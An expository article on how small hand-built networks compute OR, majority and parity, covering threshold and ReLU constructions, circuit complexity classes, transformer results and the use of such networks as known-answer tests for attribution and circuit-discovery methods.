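# Parity, majority and OR in small neural networks, and their use in testing attribution methods

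## Boolean functions, artificial neurons and attribution

A Boolean function maps a list of bits, each 0 or 1, to a single bit. Small neural networks can compute such functions, and a person can choose every weight by hand and so know exactly what each part of the network does. Researchers use these networks to check attribution methods, which score each input or internal part of a network for its contribution to an output. The main examples are OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1; majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1; and parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

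### Three functions of three bits

A truth table defines a Boolean function completely, because it lists the output for every possible input. Three bits have eight possible settings, so the truth table of a three-bit function has eight rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 Boolean functions of three bits. In the table below, S is the number of inputs that are 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | S | OR | Majority | Parity |
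|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions are symmetric, meaning that their output depends only on S and not on the order of the bits. Only 16 of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits have this property. As S runs from 0 to 3, OR gives 0, 1, 1, 1; majority gives 0, 0, 1, 1; and parity gives 0, 1, 0, 1. OR and majority each switch once as S grows, while parity switches at every step, so parity needs a larger network.

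### Threshold neurons and ReLU units

The threshold neuron goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* by McCulloch and Pitts (1943), an attempt to describe nerve cells in the notation of symbolic logic. Their neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (the contacts through which other cells excite it) are active together, but one active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop it. The net's structure never changes, so it does not learn. Synapses have no adjustable strengths, but one cell may have several synapses on another, which amounts to a whole-number weight. McCulloch and Pitts proved that, timing aside, nets can do just as much if an inhibitory synapse instead raises the threshold by one, which is a weight of −1 in modern notation.

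The modern version multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With weights 1, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 2, the input (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which reaches the threshold, so the neuron outputs 1. Changing the second bit to 0 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the neuron outputs 0.

McCulloch and Pitts drew small nets for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B", and showed that these can be joined into a net without loops for any logical combination of inputs that is false when all the inputs are false. OR, majority and parity all meet that condition, as the top row of the table shows. The proof shows that a net exists for each function, but not that a single neuron can compute it. McCulloch and Pitts added that an indefinite number of nets with different layouts can compute any such expression. An account of a network's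 internal parts therefore has to describe how the network computes its function, which the truth table doesn't determine.

Most networks that researchers now study use graded units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, when that total is positive, and 0 otherwise. With the same weights as before and a bias of −1, the input (1, 1, 0) gives 1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. The input (1, 0, 1) gives 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a threshold neuron, it is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. A ReLU has a useful gradient whenever its total is positive. Training procedures need gradients to adjust weights, and many attribution methods use gradients to compute their scores.

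### Scores for inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Let F be the function that the network computes, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input, and x′ a baseline input. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to x′. In image recognition, the list has one number for each pixel.

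The baseline is the reference value that stands for an input being absent. Using one makes sense because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. For bits, the all-zero input is the obvious choice, but a different baseline can change the result. Majority outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0) and 0 on (0, 0, 0), so the all-zero baseline gives a change of 1 to divide among the inputs. If the baseline is (1, 1, 1) instead, there is no change to divide, because majority outputs 1 there too.

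An input of zero can also carry information. In *XAI-Units*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe a medical model that receives a heart rate of 0. This value matters a great deal to the prediction, but a method that treats zero as the absence of a feature may give it an attribution score of zero. Their networks for logical formulas code true as +1 and false as −1, so 0 is not a truth value.

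Attribution methods fall broadly into two families. Perturbation methods change the inputs and measure the effect on the output. The Shapley value, for example, is an input's average marginal effect over all orders of adding the inputs to the baseline. Gradient methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. Integrated gradients, the best-known gradient method that uses a baseline, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same network, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Lee and colleagues point out that most metrics for choosing between methods are heuristics and may not rank them correctly.

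### Scores for internal components

The same question arises inside the network. A component is any internal part that one can score or remove, such as a neuron or a connection between two parts (an edge). In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a component may also be an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

Absence is harder to define for an activation (the value a component produces on a given input), which has no counterpart to the black image. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some projects overwrite the activation with zero, some with its average over a dataset, and some with its value on a different input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a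 network may rely on a component's average output as if it were a constant.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend using a second input. The experimenter picks a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in some key respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then copies activations from one run into the other. This pair can identify the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is in English, because they do the same thing in both runs.

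Noising means running the network on the clean input and replacing one component's activation with its value from the corrupted input. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it.

Denoising means running the network on the corrupted input and restoring one component's clean activation. If the behaviour comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are different tests and that neither result implies the other. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) defines a component's state as 1 when it has its clean activation and 0 when it has its corrupted one, which makes the link with Boolean functions plain. Noising starts with every component at 1 and switches one to 0, while denoising starts with every component at 0 and switches one to 1. The all-zero state has the same role here as the baseline has for inputs.

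A circuit is a subgraph of a network (some of its components and the connections between them) that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It supplies the last word of sentences such as "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output matches the full network's when the circuit is run alone. To run it alone, the experimenter replaces all activations outside the circuit with their absent values.

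A circuit is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by removing the circuit from the network. If the rest of the network still does the task, the circuit is missing at least one component.

A small Boolean network makes faithfulness easy to measure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define circuit error as the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs, and with three bits there are only eight inputs to try. Completeness is more awkward. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and joins their results with OR. Either one alone is faithful, but neither is complete. Their own test is stricter than removing the whole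 circuit, as it requires the circuit and the full network to stay alike after the removal of any subset of the circuit's parts. Twenty-six heads already have about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. (In work on input scores "completeness" has an unrelated meaning, namely that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.)

### The argument for known answers

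If an attribution method gives a high score to the background in a photograph of a bird, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned to recognise birds by their surroundings. We can't tell which without knowing how the network reached its answer, which is what the method was meant to find out.

Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for an empirical test of attribution. One test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls, but the altered images look unnatural, and the output may fall only because the network never saw anything like them in training. Another measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn by hand around the object, but this penalises a method for correctly showing that the network uses the leaf under a butterfly. They found no test that could separate a fault in the network from a fault in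 the method, so they argued from axioms instead. The same difficulty arises when scoring attention heads in a language model, because no one knows which heads the output actually depends on and so no one can tell a wrong score from a correct but surprising one.

Artificial data help only partly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a set of images with geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds. The background carries no information about the right answer, so any attribution to it is an error. Even this test relies on the assumption that the regions the network uses match the shapes. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the general objection that a network trained on data with known correlations between features and labels may still use other features to predict the labels. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

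A hand-built network removes that doubt, because its builder chose the mechanism. Lee and colleagues compare their pairs of network and dataset to unit tests in software engineering, since each pair isolates a single kind of behaviour and a failure points to the attribution method. Using a real network also makes it possible to test methods that examine a model's internals. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that classifiers made of explicit rules also have known answers, but can only test methods that rely solely on inputs and outputs.

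However, knowing the mechanism does not always determine the right score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. They call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective". Lee and colleagues give expected scores for their AND and OR networks but not for Boolean formulas in general. A hand-built network can still rule out some scores, such as a nonzero score for an input that has no connection to the output.

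### Why OR, majority and parity

The three functions differ in how often a single bit affects the output. Flipping x₁ changes the output of OR in two of the eight rows, where both other bits are 0. It changes majority in the four rows where the other two bits disagree, and it changes parity in all eight.

In OR, the causes are redundant. On the input (1, 1, 1), any one bit is enough to produce the output, so switching off one or two bits doesn't change it. Trained networks have similar redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over a task when the heads that normally perform it are disabled.

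The majority function on three bits outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. On (1, 1, 0), both active bits are necessary for this output, but on (1, 1, 1) no single bit is. How much a bit contributes therefore depends on the values of the other bits.

Flipping any one input to parity always changes the output, so flipping two leaves it unchanged. For example, switching off one bit of (1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching off a second changes it back to 1. Switching on a given bit raises the output for some values of the other bits and lowers it for others, so an attribution method that gives each input a single number must combine effects of opposite sign.

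## OR and majority: functions that one neuron can compute

The outputs of OR and majority each depend on whether S, the number of inputs that are 1, reaches a fixed value. A threshold neuron whose weights are all 1 has S as its weighted sum. It therefore computes OR with a threshold of 1 and majority with a threshold of (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of inputs and is odd, so that ties cannot occur. With a threshold of n it computes AND, which outputs 1 only when every input is 1. For three bits the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3:

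| S | Inputs with this count | OR (S ≥ 1) | Majority (S ≥ 2) | AND (S ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other weights and thresholds give the same functions. Because S is a whole number, any threshold greater than 1 and no greater than 2 works for majority of three. Weights of 2, 3 and 4 with a threshold of 5 also work, because one active input contributes at most 4 and two contribute at least 5. The third weight is twice the first even though majority treats all its inputs alike, so a larger weight does not prove that a function depends more on that input.

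Majority can also compute OR and AND if some of its inputs are fixed. Fixing the third input of a three-bit majority at 1 gives the OR of the other two, since one more active input is enough to reach the threshold of 2. Fixing it at 0 gives their AND.

### Linear separability

Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neural Circuits*, use the term "linear threshold function" for any function that one threshold neuron can compute. Such functions are also called linearly separable, a term from geometry. The four possible inputs of a two-bit function are the corners of a square, and the function is linearly separable if a straight line can separate the corners with output 1 from those with output 0. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 does this for OR by cutting off the corner (0, 0), and the line x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 does it for AND by cutting off (1, 1).

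With three bits, the inputs are the corners of a cube, and a plane separates them instead of a line. The weights determine the plane's direction, and the threshold determines its position. If the cube stands on the corner (0, 0, 0), with (1, 1, 1) directly above it, the three corners with S = 1 are a third of the way up and the three with S = 2 are two thirds of the way up. When the weights are equal, the plane is horizontal. A plane just above the bottom corner gives OR, because it separates that corner from the other seven, and a plane just below the top corner gives AND. The plane for majority passes through the centre of the cube, with four corners above and four below.

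Kilic and colleagues study another way to describe the same boundary, using two reference points, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Each input gets the label of the nearer point. Any Boolean function that two such points can represent is a linear threshold function. For two-bit AND, they use (0.5, 0.5) for 0 and (1, 1) for 1, and the line halfway between them is x₁ + x₂ = 3/2. For majority of three, the corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) work, because an input with two or three 1s is closer to (1, 1, 1).

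One can also count the intervals of a symmetric function, the stretches of S over which its output stays the same. OR, AND and majority each have two intervals, so a single boundary is enough. Parity has n + 1 intervals and is not linearly separable even for two bits.

### Exact outputs from ReLU units

A ReLU unit can output values such as 2 or 3 where a Boolean function needs 1. The usual remedy is a linear read-out, which multiplies the units' outputs by fixed numbers and adds them up, together with a constant. With a read-out, the three functions become:

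- OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − S)
- AND = ReLU(S − (n − 1))
- Majority of three = ReLU(S − 1) − ReLU(S − 2)

For three bits, the values are as follows.

| S | ReLU(1 − S) | OR | ReLU(S − 1) | ReLU(S − 2), which is AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit for majority gives the right answer when S is less than 3, but outputs 2 when S = 3. The second unit computes AND, so subtracting its output reduces the 2 to 1.

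Even for OR, whether one neuron is enough depends on how its output is read. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) presents a training method that infers a logical circuit from examples and then converts it into a ReLU network. The paper also proves that one ReLU unit cannot compute OR if its output is used directly as the answer. When all inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so the bias b cannot be positive. When only input i is 1, the output must be 1, so wᵢ + b = 1 and every weight equals 1 − b. Two active inputs then give 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but OR requires 1.

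A second ReLU solves the problem, because ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − S)) equals OR for any number of inputs. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) builds OR this way, by negating NOR, which outputs 1 only when all inputs are 0. The library generates, without any training, networks that simulate a given Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). To insert a gate into a wide layer, Bates starts from the identity matrix, which copies every value unchanged, and alters only the rows where the gate's output will go, so every altered weight has a known purpose. The ReLU does not affect the copied bits, since they are never negative.

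Majority of three inputs needs two ReLU units side by side. To prove that one unit is not enough, even with a read-out, suppose that the network's output is c · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b) + d.

1. Majority outputs 1 on four inputs and 0 on the other four. The read-out can turn only one value of the ReLU into 1 and only one into 0. (If c were 0, the output would never change.) The ReLU must therefore have one value on the first four inputs and a different value on the other four.
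2. A ReLU is never negative, so the larger of these two values is positive. The unit is active on all four inputs that have the larger value, and there it outputs its weighted sum plus b. This total must be the same for all four.
3. If the four inputs are those with output 1, compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 1, 1). The totals differ by w₁, so w₁ = 0. Comparing (1, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) gives w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 0.
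4. If they are those with output 0, comparing (0, 0, 0) with each input that has a single 1 also makes every weight 0.

With all weights at 0, the unit has the same value on every input, which contradicts the first step. This argument does not apply to OR and AND because each has one output value that occurs on only one input. Their unit has to be active only on that input, and a single input does not constrain the weights.

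The two-unit construction extends to any odd n. With m = (n + 1)/2, majority is ReLU(S − (m − 1)) − ReLU(S − m). The same formula turns any threshold neuron with whole-number weights into two ReLU units, if its weighted sum replaces S and its threshold replaces m. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states more generally that two ReLU gates can simulate one threshold gate when the inputs come from a discrete set. The inputs must be discrete because a threshold neuron jumps from 0 to 1, while a combination of ReLUs has to pass through the values in between. For majority, those values occur only when S is strictly between m − 1 and m, which can't happen on bits because S is a whole number.

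A different network for majority of three uses three ReLU units, each computing the AND of one pair of inputs, and combines their outputs with the OR construction. On (1, 1, 0) only the unit for the first pair outputs 1, while on (1, 1, 1) all three do. This network has the same truth table as the two-unit version, but its hidden units respond to particular pairs, whereas both units in the smaller network respond to the total count. Removing one hidden unit from each network would therefore give different results.

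### Flat regions

A ReLU network accepts any real numbers as inputs, so S can vary continuously from 0 to n. The output for OR rises from 0 to 1 as S goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The output for AND stays at 0 until S reaches n − 1, then rises. The output for majority of three is 0 up to S = 1, rises between 1 and 2, and stays at 1 after that. Researchers call these flat stretches saturation. The gradient is zero there, which is one cause of wrong scores from gradient methods.

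The flat stretches have different causes. In the OR network, the only unit switches off once S reaches 1, so nothing passes through it. The majority network is flat below S = 1 because both of its units are off. Above S = 2 both units are on, and the output is (S − 1) − (S − 2) = 1. Each unit still responds to every change in the inputs, but the read-out subtracts one response from the other. A unit inside a network can therefore be active and sensitive to the inputs even where the output is constant.

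On bits, flatness means that flipping an input often leaves the output unchanged. Ghoukasian and Kratsios measure this with the standard notion of influence. A bit's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the output when all inputs are equally likely. For three bits, the row counts given earlier correspond to an influence of 1/4 for OR and 1/2 for majority. For n bits, the influence for OR is 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/512 for ten bits. For majority, it is the probability that the other bits split evenly, which is about 0.08 for 101 bits. Influence falls as the number of bits grows, much faster for OR than for majority.

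### Majority in a transformer

A threshold neuron for majority has a fixed number of inputs, while a transformer's attention heads let it use the same parameters for sequences of different lengths. A head computes a score for every position in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. If the parameters that produce the scores are all 0, every position gets a weight of 1/n, which is called uniform attention. Averaging n bits with these weights gives S/n, and the next feed-forward layer can compute majority by comparing that average with 1/2. For example, the average is 2/3 for (1, 1, 0), so the answer is 1, and 1/3 for (1, 0, 0), so the answer is 0.

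*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) describes a transformer that computes majority with one layer and one head. It represents 0 and 1 by separate coordinates, so the head outputs the fraction of 0s and the fraction of 1s. A linear step subtracts the first fraction from the second and pairs the difference with a 0. The difference is 2S/n − 1, which is positive exactly when S/n is greater than 1/2. Standard transformers then apply layer normalisation, which rescales the pair but preserves which number is larger, and a linear classifier outputs the answer.

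One more active input always raises the sum in a threshold neuron by 1, but it raises the average in the transformer by only 1/n, so the transformer's margin shrinks as the input gets longer. The cases closest to the boundary on either side are S = (n − 1)/2 and S = (n + 1)/2, whose averages are 1/2 − 1/(2n) and 1/2 + 1/(2n). With three bits these are 0.33 and 0.67, but with 511 bits they are about 0.499 and 0.501.

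Comparing the average with exactly 1/2 works at every input length, but a slightly wrong boundary fails on long enough inputs. If training produces a boundary of 0.505, the model gives the right answer on every input of up to 99 bits. At 101 bits, an input with 51 ones has an average of about 0.50495, and the model wrongly outputs 0. Tests on shorter inputs would not reveal the error. Outputs of exactly 0 and 1 are harder still, because the two-ReLU ramp now has to rise from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/n, which requires weights that grow in proportion to n.

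Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured how demanding this is. For one-layer transformers whose parameters all lie between −B and B, they calculated the fraction of the parameter space that gives the right answer on every input of length n. For majority, in a model without position information, the fraction shrinks as 1/(n log n). It doesn't shrink at all for returning the first bit, and it shrinks as 1/n³ for looking up the bit at a given position, in a model with position information.

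Zhu and Chiang then trained models on sequences of up to 51 bits and tested them at about ten times that length. Mean accuracy over 20 runs was 100% for the first bit, 82.6% for majority and 59.6% for the look-up task, which ranked the tasks in the same order as the fractions of exact solutions. The comparison covers only three tasks, and one result did not fit the pattern. When they added sine and cosine position information to the majority model, the fraction of exact solutions shrank faster, as 1/(n³ log n), yet accuracy was higher, at 87.5%. They point out that training does not sample parameters evenly from the region, so the region's size need not predict what training finds.

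Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on majority, with sequences averaging 50 bits, and tested them on sequences averaging up to 250. The model without position information generalised best, and the one that encoded position with sines and cosines did worst. Zhu and Chiang used different position codes and also scaled the attention scores by log n, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Majority doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, but it is still unclear how much harm order information does in training.

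### AC⁰ and TC⁰

Circuit complexity studies how many logic gates a function needs as its number of inputs, n, grows. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a function defined for every n needs a family of circuits, one for each n.

AC⁰ is the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with constant depth and polynomial size. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. Constant depth means the depth stays below a fixed limit for all n, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. OR is in AC⁰ because a single gate computes it.

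Majority is not in AC⁰. A direct circuit uses one AND gate for every group of (n + 1)/2 inputs and joins the results with an OR gate. This takes 3 AND gates for three inputs, 10 for five and 352,716 for twenty-one. Extra layers reduce the number of gates, but no fixed number of layers brings it down to a polynomial in n. Polynomial size is enough if the depth can grow in proportion to log n. The AC⁰ result describes how circuit size grows with n, so it doesn't rule out a small circuit for a particular n, such as three.

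TC⁰ has the same limits on depth and size as AC⁰ but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. One such gate computes majority, so majority is in TC⁰. Since majority is not in AC⁰, TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰.

The choice of gates also affects how easily people can read a circuit. Ghoukasian and Kratsios build their networks from AND, OR and XOR (parity). They leave out majority because, they argue, English has no equally simple word for it. People often take "most" to mean clearly more than half, and they verify "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some". Without a majority gate, the networks need several gates to compute a function that one threshold neuron can compute.

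The same two classes also separate hard attention from saturated attention. Under hard attention, a head takes its value from the single position with the highest score. Earlier work had shown that transformers of this kind can only compute functions in AC⁰, which excludes majority. Merrill and colleagues studied saturated attention, where a head averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. When every position ties, attention is uniform, so these transformers can compute majority and are not limited to AC⁰.

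They also proved that, with floating-point numbers, everything a saturated transformer computes is in TC⁰. This means that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can replace the transformer at any given input length. The proof depends on the number format. If the model could use arbitrary fractions, one head could pack the whole input into a single number, and the next step could compute any function of it. The proof also does not cover softmax attention, which practical transformers use and which gives every position some weight.

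Merrill and colleagues' proof allows an unrelated circuit for each input length, so it left open whether one procedure could generate all the circuits. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) shows that one can, for attention that averages over ties.

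## Parity: why one neuron fails and how several layers compute it

Parity changes whenever S increases by 1, and a single threshold neuron cannot compute it even for two inputs. Two-input parity is the XOR ("exclusive or") function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

### The XOR proof

Suppose that a threshold neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t computes XOR. Each of the four inputs gives an inequality:

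- On (0, 0) the output is 0, so 0 < t.
- On (1, 0) the output is 1, so w₁ ≥ t.
- On (0, 1) the output is 1, so w₂ ≥ t.
- On (1, 1) the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ < t.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t > t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last inequality.

If the four two-bit inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, XOR (the parity of two bits) is 1 at both ends of one diagonal and 0 at both ends of the other. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. A threshold neuron can't compute the parity of more than two bits either, because fixing all but two of its inputs at 0 would leave a neuron that computes XOR.

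### Minsky and Papert's theorem

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a much stronger result in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their machine also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it adds up terms instead of raw bits, and each term can be any Boolean function of some of the bits. One extra term is enough for XOR, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. For three bits, the sum needs a product of all three:

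x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

On (1, 1, 1) this gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and on (1, 1, 0) it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Minsky and Papert proved that parity of n bits needs at least one term that depends on all n bits. Their proof starts by supposing that no term depends on more than k bits.

1. Any Boolean function of k bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits, so one can replace every term with products of at most k bits.
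2. Reordering the bits does not change their parity. One can therefore average the weights over all orderings, and the machine still computes parity. All products of the same size now have the same weight.
3. On an input with S ones, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j of the S ones. This is a polynomial in S of degree j, so the whole sum is a polynomial in S of degree at most k.
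4. The sum must be below the threshold at S = 0, above it at S = 1, below it at S = 2, and so on up to S = n. (If it equals the threshold somewhere, lowering the threshold slightly removes the tie.) The sum therefore crosses the threshold n times, but a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times. Hence k is at least n.

Some readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. The theorem only covers machines with one layer of terms, and only rules out parity if every term leaves out part of the input. A network can avoid this limit by having hidden units that read every input, or by having more than one hidden layer. (A hidden unit is one whose output goes to other units.)

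### Networks with one hidden layer

The most direct network for parity has one hidden unit for every input pattern with an odd number of 1s. For three bits, these patterns are 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each unit has a weight of +1 for every bit that is 1 in its pattern and −1 for every bit that is 0, and its threshold is the number of 1s in the pattern. Each mismatched bit lowers the sum by 1, so the unit fires only on its own pattern. The output neuron computes the OR of the hidden units.

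On (1, 1, 1), the unit for 111 has a sum of 3 and fires, while the other three have a sum of −1 and stay off, so the output is 1. On (1, 1, 0), the unit for 111 has a sum of 2, which is below its threshold of 3. The other three have sums of 0, 0 and −2, all below their threshold of 1, so the output is 0.

If each hidden unit computes an AND and the output unit computes their OR, parity of n bits needs 2^(n−1) hidden units, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s. A single unit cannot cover several of these patterns, because an AND that ignores a bit fires on two patterns that differ only in that bit, and one of the two has an even number of 1s.

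The number of hidden units falls to n if each one checks how many inputs are 1 instead of matching one pattern. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network of this kind that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986. The hidden units are threshold neurons with input weights of 1 and thresholds of 1, 2, …, n. On an input with S ones, the first S units fire. The output neuron gives the hidden units weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and has a threshold of 1/2.

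The eight-bit input 11011010 has S = 5, so five units fire and the output neuron receives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which reaches the threshold of 1/2. With a sixth active input, the sum would be 0.

ReLU units can do the same with a linear read-out:

Parity = ReLU(S) − 2ReLU(S − 1) + 2ReLU(S − 2) − … ± 2ReLU(S − (n − 1))

The first unit gives the output a slope of 1. At S = 1 the second unit switches on and changes the slope to −1, at S = 2 the third changes it back to 1, and so on, so the output zigzags between 0 and 1. For S = 5 the formula gives 5 − 8 + 6 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for S = 6 it gives 6 − 10 + 8 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

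Unlike the ReLU networks for OR and majority, the zigzag has no flat stretches. But when the inputs are bits, S is a whole number, and the zigzag bends at every whole number from 1 to n − 1, so the gradient does not exist at those points.

### Deeper networks

Parity can also be built up from pairs of bits, because the parity of a list is the XOR of the parities of its two halves. With n = 2, the zigzag formula becomes ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1), which computes XOR with two units. A tree of these blocks computes parity for more bits. On 11011010, the tree works as follows:

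1. Four blocks take the pairs 11, 01, 10 and 10 and output 0, 1, 1 and 1.
2. Two blocks take the pairs 01 and 11 and output 1 and 0.
3. The last block takes 10 and outputs 1.

Each block replaces two values with one, so n bits need n − 1 blocks, or 2(n − 1) units. No unit in the first layer reads more than two inputs. This is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem because later layers combine the results.

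The blocks could also compute XOR as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). Here one unit responds only to the pair 10 and the other only to 01, whereas both units in the first formula depend on the sum a + b.

The smallest of the five networks repeatedly folds the range of S in half. When n is a power of two, such as 8, the first fold is like folding a strip of paper numbered 0 to 8 at the 4. Then 5 lands on 3, 6 on 2, 7 on 1 and 8 on 0, so every number lands on one with the same parity. The fold replaces s with min(s, M − s), where M = 8, and two ReLU units compute this as ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − M/2). The next two folds use M = 4 and M = 2, after which only 0 and 1 remain.

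| S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After M = 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After M = 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After M = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the input with S = 5, the values are 5, 3, 1 and 1. Each fold needs a layer of two units, so the network has 2 log₂ n units. If n is not a power of two, the folds can start from the next power of two.

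Folding uses fewer units because each fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, to 2, 4 and then 8. In a single hidden layer where every unit takes S as input, each unit adds only one bend.

The folded graph is exactly the zigzag, including the values between whole numbers. The two networks therefore have the same output and the same gradient for all inputs between 0 and 1. A method that scores inputs using only outputs and gradients must give both networks the same scores, even though their hidden units compute different functions.

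### What each network costs

The next table compares the five networks. It leaves out the output neuron or read-out when counting units but includes the connections into it.

| Network | Hidden units for n bits | Units, n = 8 | Hidden layers, n = 8 | Connections, n = 8 | Units, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per odd pattern | 2^(n−1) | 128 | 1 | 1,152 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Threshold units with alternating signs | n | 8 | 1 | 72 | 64 |
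| ReLU zigzag | n | 8 | 1 | 72 | 64 |
| Tree of XOR blocks | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 3 | 42 | 126 |
| Folding | 2 log₂ n | 6 | 3 | 26 | 12 |

The tree has more units than the zigzag but fewer connections, because most of its units receive only a few values. The number of connections grows in proportion to n in both the tree and the folding network. In the two counting networks with one hidden layer, each of the n hidden units receives all n inputs, so the number of connections grows as n².

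The zigzag, the tree and the folding network are the same network for two inputs, and divide the computation differently only when there are three or more.

### Lower bounds on gates and wires

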